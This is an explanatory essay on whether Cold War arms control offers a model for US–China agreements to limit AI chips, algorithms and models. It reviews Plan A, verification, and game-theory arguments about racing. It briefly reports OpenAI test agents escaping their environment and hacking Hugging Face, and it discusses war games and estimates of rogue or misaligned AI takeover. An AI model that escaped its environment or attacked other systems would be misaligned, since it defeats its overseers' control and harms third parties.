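# Cold War arms control as a model for AI, and the prospects for agreements to limit algorithms

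## What arms control is, and what it would mean to control algorithms

Arms control means that potential enemies agree to limits on developing, testing, holding or using weapons. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear forces from the 1960s onward while still aiming them at each other. Some analysts now ask whether the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, could restrain artificial intelligence in a similar way. The most disputed version would limit algorithms, the methods people use to design, train and run AI systems.

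### The aims of arms control

The standard account of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon, who reprints the key passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls it the most widely used definition of the term. Schelling and Halperin argue that enemies always share some interests, because both would like to avoid a war that neither wants and to spend less on preparing for one. Arms control therefore aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it happens, and cheaper to prepare for. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, Schelling used game theory to make the same argument. He wrote that military preparation is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, so even enemies can find bargains that leave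 both better off.

None of the three aims requires fewer weapons. That separates arms control from disarmament, whose supporters regard weapons themselves as the main cause of war. Larsen and Wirtz's *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) says an arms control agreement could even let states add some kinds of weapons if that made a crisis less dangerous. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, argued in 1961 that both sides should build retaliatory forces that could survive a surprise attack, since neither would then gain by striking first. Many disarmament campaigners thought Schelling and Halperin had betrayed the cause.

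The founders also dropped the older assumption that political tension had to ease before enemies could agree on anything substantial. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, goes further and argues that the absence of trust is the reason to conclude a treaty that each side can check. But a state that signs makes its security depend partly on its adversary's good behaviour, and it may have to open sensitive sites to foreign inspectors. Donald Brennan, another of the early theorists, therefore proposed that an agreement should remove more danger than its own controls introduce. A limit on AI would have to pass the same test, reducing the risk from unrestrained competition by more than the risk it adds from cheating.

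Arms control also doesn't need a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States cut its deployed short-range stockpile by about 5,000 warheads and the Soviet side cut its own by about 13,000. The speed had a drawback here too, because the two sides had not agreed on how to check the pledges, and doubts persist about whether Russia fully carried out its own.

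### The record from 1946 to 2026

The first attempt at Cold War arms control failed, but it is the proposal from that period most like a limit on algorithms, because it covered the processes for making a bomb as well as the bomb itself. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work in atomic energy. The design came from an American board that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board wanted the authority to own the facilities, materials and processes that a bomb requires, rather than rely mainly on inspection, and to have its scientists develop atomic energy for peaceful ends. Baruch added punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could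 veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each order suited the country that proposed it, because only the United States had the bomb. It would surrender the weapon only once controls were working, while the Soviet foreign minister denounced the American plan as a device for preserving the US monopoly. When the commission voted on December 31, ten members were in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked adoption. Better drafting might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would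 not have given it up.

Agreement came after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which took the American and Soviet governments close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications "hotline", which the White House (1963) described as a "limited but practical step". The hotline is the classic confidence-building measure, a modest arrangement that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. The partial test ban followed in August. Negotiators had been stuck for eight years on inspections of underground tests, which the Soviet government feared would be a cover for spying. They finished in twelve days once they left underground tests out, because the remaining ban, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, required no on-site inspections.

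The table lists the main steps. Its figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) and, for the last row, from the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

| Year | Agreement or proposal | What it limited | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan (never adopted) | National control of the means of making atomic bombs | Production and know-how |
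| 1963 | Hotline | No weapons; it linked Washington and Moscow for emergencies | None |
| 1963 | Partial test ban | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Testing |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that had none | Spread |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen near existing levels | Numbers |
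| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against missiles: two sites each, 100 interceptor launchers per site | Numbers and quality |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres | A whole class |
| 1991 | START I | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Numbers |
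| 2011 | New START (signed 2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Numbers |

Only the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty survive from the treaties in the table. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, START I expired in 2009, and New START expired on February 5, 2026 with no successor. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements rarely made either side change its planned forces much, though the talks were often one of the few channels open between the two governments.

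### Counting weapons and limiting what they can do

A treaty can limit how many weapons a state has, or it can limit their capabilities, such as range, accuracy and the number of warheads each one carries. The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited numbers almost exclusively. It froze the United States at 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union at 1,618, but it did not limit warheads. Both sides were therefore able to make their forces far more powerful without violating the agreement, by fitting several warheads to one missile.

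Negotiators did try to limit the quality of weapons as well as their number. The ABM Treaty forbade each side to develop, test or deploy a defence of its whole territory, and it banned testing or deploying interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. A 1974 treaty banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have barred tests of new land-based intercontinental missiles with more than ten warheads. But negotiations were still mainly about numbers. By 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts his complaint that the two governments argued over totals while ignoring accuracy, speed of delivery and other improvements that might tempt one side to strike first. New START, a quarter of a century later, explicitly left both sides free to modernize their weapons within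 its numerical limits.

One reason for the preference is that numbers are easier to check. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo but not how accurate the missile inside is. Verification, or checking that the other side is complying, took two main forms. National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to watch the other side's forces from outside their territory. In on-site inspections, one side's officials enter the other's bases and factories to look and count, as New START allowed up to eighteen times a year. No arrangement catches every violation, and the designers of START I aimed only to deter and detect those large enough to matter militarily.

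A limit on algorithms would be a limit on quality rather than quantity, and the Cold War record on limiting quality is weaker. That alone does not make algorithms impossible to limit, since the ABM Treaty did restrict development.

### What an AI algorithm is

Most present-day AI systems learn from examples, rather than following rules that programmers write out for tasks such as translating a sentence or finding a flaw in software. Programmers set up a large mathematical network, show it enormous amounts of text, images or other material, and let a training procedure adjust the network a little after each error until its answers improve. These systems depend on chips to do the arithmetic, data to learn from, and algorithms. Algorithms, as the term is used here, are the methods for using chips and data to build and run the system: the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting it, the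 way of rewarding good answers, and the techniques for running the finished system, such as letting it reason at length before it replies.

Training produces a model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. The weights are stored in a file, and a thief who copies it gets one finished model. Someone who learns the algorithm can make new models, given chips and data. Algorithms are also the least tangible of these things. Chips are made in factories, draw electricity and fill large data centres, but a new training method may fit in a few pages of notes or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. In 2017, a public research paper introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

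Better algorithms act like extra chips. Specialists use "compute" for the computation that goes into training or running AI, and for the stock of chips that supplies it. Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less of it. As a rough formula:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a treaty allowed each side 10,000 chips and methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years those chips would do what 80,000 would have done with the original methods, without either side breaking the treaty. This calculation somewhat overstates the contribution of algorithms, because some methods help only at large scale and researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, so chips and methods are complements more than substitutes. A cap on hardware alone would still become less restrictive over time, much as a cap on launchers did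 once missiles carried more warheads.

### What an agreement could limit

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, defines arms control as covering the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. A limit on AI methods with military value fits that definition, but AI is an unusually broad technology. It is dual-use, meaning that it has civilian and military applications, and Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity. A treaty banning all AI would resemble a nineteenth-century pact against industrialization. Any workable agreement has to limit something narrower, and there are four candidates.

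States could limit chips and compute, for instance by capping the number of advanced AI chips in each side's data centres. This is the closest AI equivalent to the SALT limits on launchers, because chips, like launchers, can be counted.

Agreements could instead limit research and methods, for example by banning experiments in which AI systems design their own successors without human review. The Cold War offers few precedents for this beyond the Baruch Plan, and earlier history is discouraging. Between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing, but as Lamberth and Scharre point out, none tried to stop the spread of the underlying chemistry or engineering. States could evade even these narrower rules. The ban on poison gas agreed before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, and at Ypres Germany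 released chlorine from canisters. A ban on a named training method would be open to the same kind of evasion.

A third possibility is to limit trained models and their capabilities, whatever method produced them. Two states might promise not to build or release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Or they might agree to keep anyone else from getting the weights of their strongest models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from transferring their weapons.

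States could also limit how the technology is used, rather than the technology itself, and they have already started to. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not restrict any chip, method or model, and it includes no way to check compliance. The ban on blinding lasers is similar, but binding. It prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, without limiting a laser's power.

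Algorithm control, in the strict sense, is an agreement between states that limits AI methods, research on them, or the trained models they produce, including those models' capabilities. A cap on chips would slow the search for better methods, because experiments need chips, but methods could still improve. A rule about the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions would not affect them at all. The distinction matters because many people who call AI arms control feasible are thinking of limits on chips or uses, while many who call it hopeless are thinking of limits on algorithms, so the two groups may disagree less than they suppose.

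An algorithm race is a competition in which rival states push for better AI methods because each fears that the other will get them first. Such a race and a practical way to limit algorithms could each exist without the other.

### The dispute

Analysts take three positions on these possibilities. Some think the lessons of the Cold War apply to AI, because governments that deeply distrusted each other still found limits worth keeping. Others expect an algorithm race and think no agreement can contain it, because methods are easy to hide and a lead in them may be too valuable to give up. A third group denies that AI is an arms race and would limit agreements to certain uses of AI, such as controlling nuclear weapons.

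They disagree on five questions. Are the United States and China racing for better algorithms? Could each side check the other's chips and training runs? Can an agreement limit research and algorithms themselves, or only the hardware they depend on? Would limits leave both sides better off, or would one side always do better by refusing? Could the United States, China and Russia conclude such an agreement given their current relations?

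## The case that Cold War lessons transfer to AI

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) argues that the nuclear experience, adapted with care, is the best guide governments have for dealing with AI. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I as President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote it in the last year of his life with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his study of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

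Kissinger and Allison's main lesson from the Cold War is that enemies can find "islands of shared interests" during an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Each also worried that terrorists or rogue officers might seize a weapon in either country, so each had reason to tell the other how it secured its arsenal. Once both could retaliate after a first strike, they began to limit their own forces and look for ways to get the other side to do the same. Some restraint came earlier, such as the ban on atmospheric tests, which protected both populations from fallout. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison argued that the two AI superpowers, the United States and China, had a short time to set rules between themselves because only they could train the most advanced models.

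Kissinger and Allison admit that the technologies differ. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI and compete fiercely. Inspectors can count warheads, and the superpowers accepted limits where they could verify compliance. AI advances in people's heads and in laboratories. They write, "Nuclear weapons are tangible; the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual." Arms control also took decades, and AI is moving too fast for such long negotiations.

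They also reject some of the boldest proposals for AI, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's to abolish the technology. In their view, these repeat nuclear-era plans that failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. They say no great power has ever declined to develop a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Their version of AI arms control therefore resembles the hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than it does limits on algorithms.

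Their requests were therefore modest. They wanted President Biden and President Xi to meet and tell each other how they judged the risks, what they were doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how they kept their companies from exporting dangers. A joint group of scientists would advise them. Later there might be an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Some of this has happened, though none of it limits the development of AI. The two presidents made their statement on nuclear launch decisions in 2024, and unofficial expert talks had begun before the essay. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University counts 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

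### Why enemies might agree

Later writers have taken these lessons further than Kissinger and Allison did, starting from a catastrophe that would hit both sides. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, thinks the shared danger is greater than it was with nuclear weapons. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he points out that a country's own warheads were never likely to turn on it, but superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task, might. That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo adds that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, could greatly help a president who wants to become a dictator at home,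 so he thinks even people who don't fear losing control of AI have a reason to want a deal.

Some American hawks share this fear. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, told a House committee that the United States should get AI to its soldiers faster and outcompete China commercially and militarily. In the same testimony, he invoked the Cuban Missile Crisis, said that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived", and suggested that a deal with Beijing might be possible if verification worked.

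A common danger only helps if both governments believe in it, and Kokotajlo doubts that they do. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect to prevail in the long run. He hopes that more incidents, and a growing sense that China won't catch up, will change their minds. His team has run about 100 war games on AI, and in a fair number the players representing the United States and China agreed to a radical shutdown. They usually agreed too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

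Enemies have also made agreements without trusting each other. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* lists Cold War cooperation on accidental nuclear escalation, proliferation, and chemical and biological weapons, and suggests the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, as the present-day counterpart. Scott Alexander, an essayist who wrote parts of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal has to be "trustless", meaning that it should leave each side better off even if the other tries its hardest to cheat.

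Kokotajlo also cites a precedent from before arms control, the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Cooperation between the two countries was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They then coordinated a war for years, even while Soviet spies were stealing the secrets of the atomic bomb. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact over AI, rather than a treaty that the two sides sign and then carry out separately. The comparison is limited because the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy and fell out soon after defeating it.

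The argument also depends on preparation. Schelling and Halperin published their book eleven years before SALT I, so the theory was ready when the two governments wanted to bargain. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever already has a plausible plan. Advocates therefore want officials to work on a deal before either government is ready to sign it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Cold War governments were not always so well prepared, though, and set up even the hotline only after a crisis.

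### Chips in the role of fissile material

Advocates of a deal argue that governments could count chips, even if they can't count the ideas that Kissinger and Allison conceded are the essence of AI. A state that knows how a bomb works still can't build one without enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, specialized plants to make, so nuclear inspectors track the material rather than the knowledge. Advanced chips might play the same role in AI. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Only a few factories can make the chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the machines needed to make the most advanced ones.

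Control of inputs is a recurring theme in the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). In one of them, a study of nuclear verification, Baker concludes that checking AI agreements might become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips. Supporters of chip controls also recognize that the comparison fails in places. Hatz reports that chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to detect. The release of a trained model's weights also has no direct nuclear parallel.

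Another difference is that a nuclear explosion needs a minimum quantity of fissile material, however clever the designer, whereas nobody knows of a comparable minimum number of chips for dangerous AI as algorithms improve. Alexander accepts that agreements not based on trust become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware. Chip controls would therefore work for a decade or two, but not indefinitely unless something also slowed progress in algorithms.

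### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed design for such a deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 90-page scenario published in July 2026, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The deal is meant to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

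*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the plan year by year. In 2029 an American president proposes an agreement and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their big purchases and sales of chips, starting with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training pauses, though companies can keep running their existing models, and devices in the data centres confirm that no one is training new ones. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute, and most of the world has joined a "Consortium". Chips then go only to licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

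Research restarts in 2030. Companies have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), but customers' use of AI stays private. The two governments each regulate their own companies and together raise a shared limit on capabilities. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses there. Researchers, by now mostly AI systems, spend the next five years learning how to make AI reliably do what people intend. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and careful development toward superintelligence begins.

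Plan A would publish algorithms rather than keep them secret like weapons designs. Kokotajlo says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he calls a serious concession that might attract China, and in return would lock in some of its lead in chips. If every government can read every company's methods, none has to fear that a rival laboratory is about to find a decisive one in secret. But a state with hidden chips could use the published methods too, and nobody can recall an algorithm once it is out. The Consortium therefore steers companies away from algorithmic breakthroughs and towards progress that comes from using more chips, which a government can switch off. This makes Plan A a form of algorithm control enforced through chips.

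*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, calls it essentially "an arms control deal". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half of one, because it explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to ban.

The idea of a penalty for breakout, a sudden or secret advance by a party that had agreed to restraint, comes from nuclear deterrence. Under the proposed deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy the chips rather than lose them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. This would return both countries roughly to where they were before the agreement, in theory without killing anyone.

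The scenario's authors think Plan A is unlikely. According to Hamamoto, they individually put its probability at 3 to 15 percent, and that of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50 percent. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25 percent chance under the race, though he has little confidence in the exact figures. In August 2026 the group suggested that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and seek an international agreement afterwards.

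### A one-month convention and a slower frontier

The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a much shorter pause, in Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026). Experts would define in advance a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel would judge when AI had crossed it. The United States would then stop frontier development for one month and host a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and many other issues. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. If the United States leads by more than a month, as MacAskill expects, the pause would do it little harm.

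His model is the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States largely wrote, and he assumes that Washington would again make most of the decisions. He grants that the United Nations has been fairly weak and puts more weight on narrower agreements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also thinks the West distrusts China considerably less than it distrusted the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. Some groups want far more than a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades.

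Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face have changed his mind. He wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, and then common safety standards and limits on the speed of development among companies in democratic countries. In the last stage, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, "to the extent this is possible". He also writes that the United States could pace development without losing its lead.

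Amodei's language about China is harsh. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) disputes his claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, calling it more asserted than demonstrated. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that Beijing can't be expected to negotiate with people who call it "militarily existential". The Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with it four years later. The terms of a deal may be a bigger obstacle than harsh language. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

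### What scholars borrow and what they reject

Hardly any of the scholars in Hatz's review want to copy a nuclear institution outright. They discuss the IAEA most and criticize it heavily as a model. It has had trouble enforcing its rules, its methods suit uranium better than software that changes every few months, and no event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Most also reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept it for some military uses. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful. It gives analysts a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable, because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. It also provides warnings, above all from the Baruch Plan, about deals that lock in one country's advantage.

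McNamara's (2024) paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the less formal parts of nuclear arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped to create a taboo, and a similar norm could stigmatize dangerous AI practices. Networks of scientists and officials designed many of the nuclear safeguards, and AI needs such networks too. McNamara also revives a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one side takes a small step to reduce tension and invites the other to match it, much as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991. These measures could start sooner than Plan A because they don't require data centre inspections, but they would also impose less restraint. McNamara sees a weakness in the comparison, because many AI experts work closely with companies that have money at stake, whereas the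 nuclear scientists worked on government programmes.

A study by Ding, included in Hatz's review, qualifies the claim that trust is unnecessary. Ding looked at American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. A general description was enough for simple devices, but more complex ones required close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI safety methods may well be of the complex kind.

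### What has to be true

The position depends on each side being able to check compliance with the limits. Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a state would need more than a decade to turn the missing 1.5 percent into a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate its rivals. A breakthrough in algorithms could shorten that time.

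An agreement also has to benefit both sides. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race, while the United States could slow down without letting China overtake it. But Boudreaux, another author in Hatz's review, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible in the 1960s only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and found that they both wanted to stop those weapons from spreading. Boudreaux thinks a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

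Rivals must also be able to reach a deal and keep it despite their hostility. The Cold War record is encouraging about reaching deals, but there is less reason to expect them to last, since Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement in its Plan A, which needs to last eleven years, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten.

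## The case that an algorithm race will come and cannot be limited by agreement

Many analysts doubt that Washington and Beijing would ever sign a deal like Plan A, let alone keep it for ten years. They expect an algorithm race and don't think any agreement could stop it. An early forecast, Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), predicted an AI arms race unlike those over battleships and nuclear weapons, because AI is software. Many countries would develop new algorithms for their own purposes, and many governments would have reasons to act alone.

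Several authors each supply part of the case, which runs as follows.

1. Better algorithms promise large military and economic gains. The historian Hal Brands wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion column of April 2023, which the Qatar Tribune reprinted, that experts on all sides expect outsized rewards for the country that uses AI best.
2. Outsiders can't count algorithms or see them. The political scientist Sarah Kreps says so in a RAND and Perry World House collection on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work: Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).
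3. The same methods serve civilian industry, and private companies develop many of them in the open. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, concluded in April 2018, in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, that this makes most attempts to ban AI or contain its spread infeasible.
4. The great powers distrust each other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, maintain that China wants an agreement partly because it intends to cheat.
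5. Therefore each power will race, and no consensus on limits will form.

Some of these conditions also held in the Cold War. The superpowers distrusted each other and both expected to gain from better missiles, yet they reached agreements. The pessimists think the combination of conditions is new. In their view, each side would be tempted to cheat because the gains are large, and could do so because its methods are hidden. Inspections thorough enough to catch the cheating would expose commercial and military secrets, so neither side would allow them, and each would assume the worst about the other.

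### The value of a lead

Brands argues that states accept limits when they no longer expect to gain much without them. Cold War arms control took off in the 1970s, he writes, once Washington and Moscow had reached a rough stalemate and one more missile didn't matter much. He sees no such stalemate in AI. The United States was ahead when he wrote, but China was investing heavily, and neither would want to slow down in a race with such high stakes. Kania also thought it unlikely that any major military would accept limits on technologies so important and fast-moving.

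David Tan, who teaches finance at the American University of the Middle East, thinks a stalemate may never come. In *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he argues that nuclear deterrence worked because enough submarines and hardened silos would survive a surprise attack to strike back, so neither side could ever act with impunity. The winner of a race to AGI might be able to, perhaps permanently. Its system could keep improving itself while sabotaging the rival's, and could lock the rival out of the rival's own military networks. Tan expects that a government that couldn't count on retaliating later would deploy a system it knew to be unsafe rather than wait.

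Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adapts a mathematical model that economists use to decide when a company should make an investment it can't undo. In such models, a bigger possible loss is normally a reason to wait. Tan finds that this stops being true when the loss would fall on both competitors, whichever of them caused it.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose one of two states is certain to deploy AGI, and this causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, in which each state loses *D*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that deployed first gets *W* and the other gets *S*.

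payoff from going first = (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

payoff from going second = (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*

advantage of going first = (1 − *p*)(*W* − *S*)

The loss from the catastrophe, *D*, cancels out of the comparison. If the chance of catastrophe is one half, and the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, going first is better by 50 whether each side would lose a thousand or a million in the catastrophe. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". He calls the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". He finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments become loss-making but neither side has any more reason to hold back. He also expects the race to continue after "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction. Kokotajlo hopes that more incidents will instead bring the two governments to a deal.

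The calculation assumes that someone will deploy. If both states could be sure of each other's restraint, neither would face the loss *pD*, and a worse catastrophe would make restraint more attractive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint restraint if each could rely on the other. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the gain from being first. He replies that their model applies to states that have not yet started racing, while his applies to states that have.

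Tan doesn't think the race is unstoppable either. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system would not cancel out, because the other side doesn't bear it. Sharing the winnings would raise *S* and so reduce the advantage of going first. He thinks checks on research could slow the race while AGI is still in development, but that a state close to success would be tempted to break out unless the loser was also promised a share. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to relying on fear to produce restraint than to agreements that change the payoffs.

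The case also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute observes that whether AI looks like a race depends partly on whether people expect a "super weapon" more important than nuclear arms. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND and Perry World House collection, doubts that AGI could disarm a state with well-protected nuclear forces.

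### Hidden methods and civilian uses

Kreps contrasts AI with the countable hardware that Cold War treaties covered. Developers can copy code, conceal it or show only part of it, and much of what makes one AI system better than another lies in private data and proprietary software. A state that opened its laboratories while its rival's stayed closed could put itself at a disadvantage. Brands likewise says that military uses of AI aren't typically visible from outer space.

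Kania saw almost the reverse problem in 2018, when researchers shared ideas across borders and anyone could buy the products. The Islamic State was already using cheap commercial drones to gather intelligence and support its fighters from the air. Published methods spread too easily for a treaty to contain, and a treaty would also struggle to limit those that companies keep secret. The secret methods matter more to the balance between two powers, since neither gains a lead from a technique that both can look up. Plan A would deal with secrecy by having companies publish their methods, but that would worsen the problem Kania saw.

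Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND and Perry World House collection, give the most careful account of why civilian uses make a technology harder to control by agreement. Civilian uses can't be the whole explanation, because many dual-use technologies, including nuclear and chemical ones, have come under international control. They look at how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and at how widely the technology is used across a country's economy and armed forces.

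If the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, as most warships and merchant ships do, inspectors don't have to see very much. If they look alike but the technology is used in only a few specialized places, inspectors can look closely without learning much else. IAEA staff, for example, could examine a nuclear power plant without finding out anything important about the host's conventional forces. Military and civilian AI systems, however, look almost the same and are used in everything from logistics to weapons design. To check a large AI model, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner uses it. A rival could use that information to find military weaknesses or copy commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of similarity and wide use the "dead zone" for arms control, where governments refuse inspections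 even when both would benefit from restraint.

They also expect AI to move other technologies into the dead zone. Cabins and life support for the crew help make a warship recognizable. A cargo vessel that steers itself could carry missile launchers and still look like a cargo vessel. A drone network for monitoring crops might need only small changes to scout a battlefield.

Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a model that can draft legal documents, write phishing emails and help design proteins in a single day, without any change that an inspector could find. They claim that computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity all cannot be inspected or capped. (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of this part of the article, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.) The example supports the claim for trained models, whose uses can change without any outward sign,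 but not for electricity or chips, which take up space and which power companies and manufacturers already measure.

### The expectation of cheating

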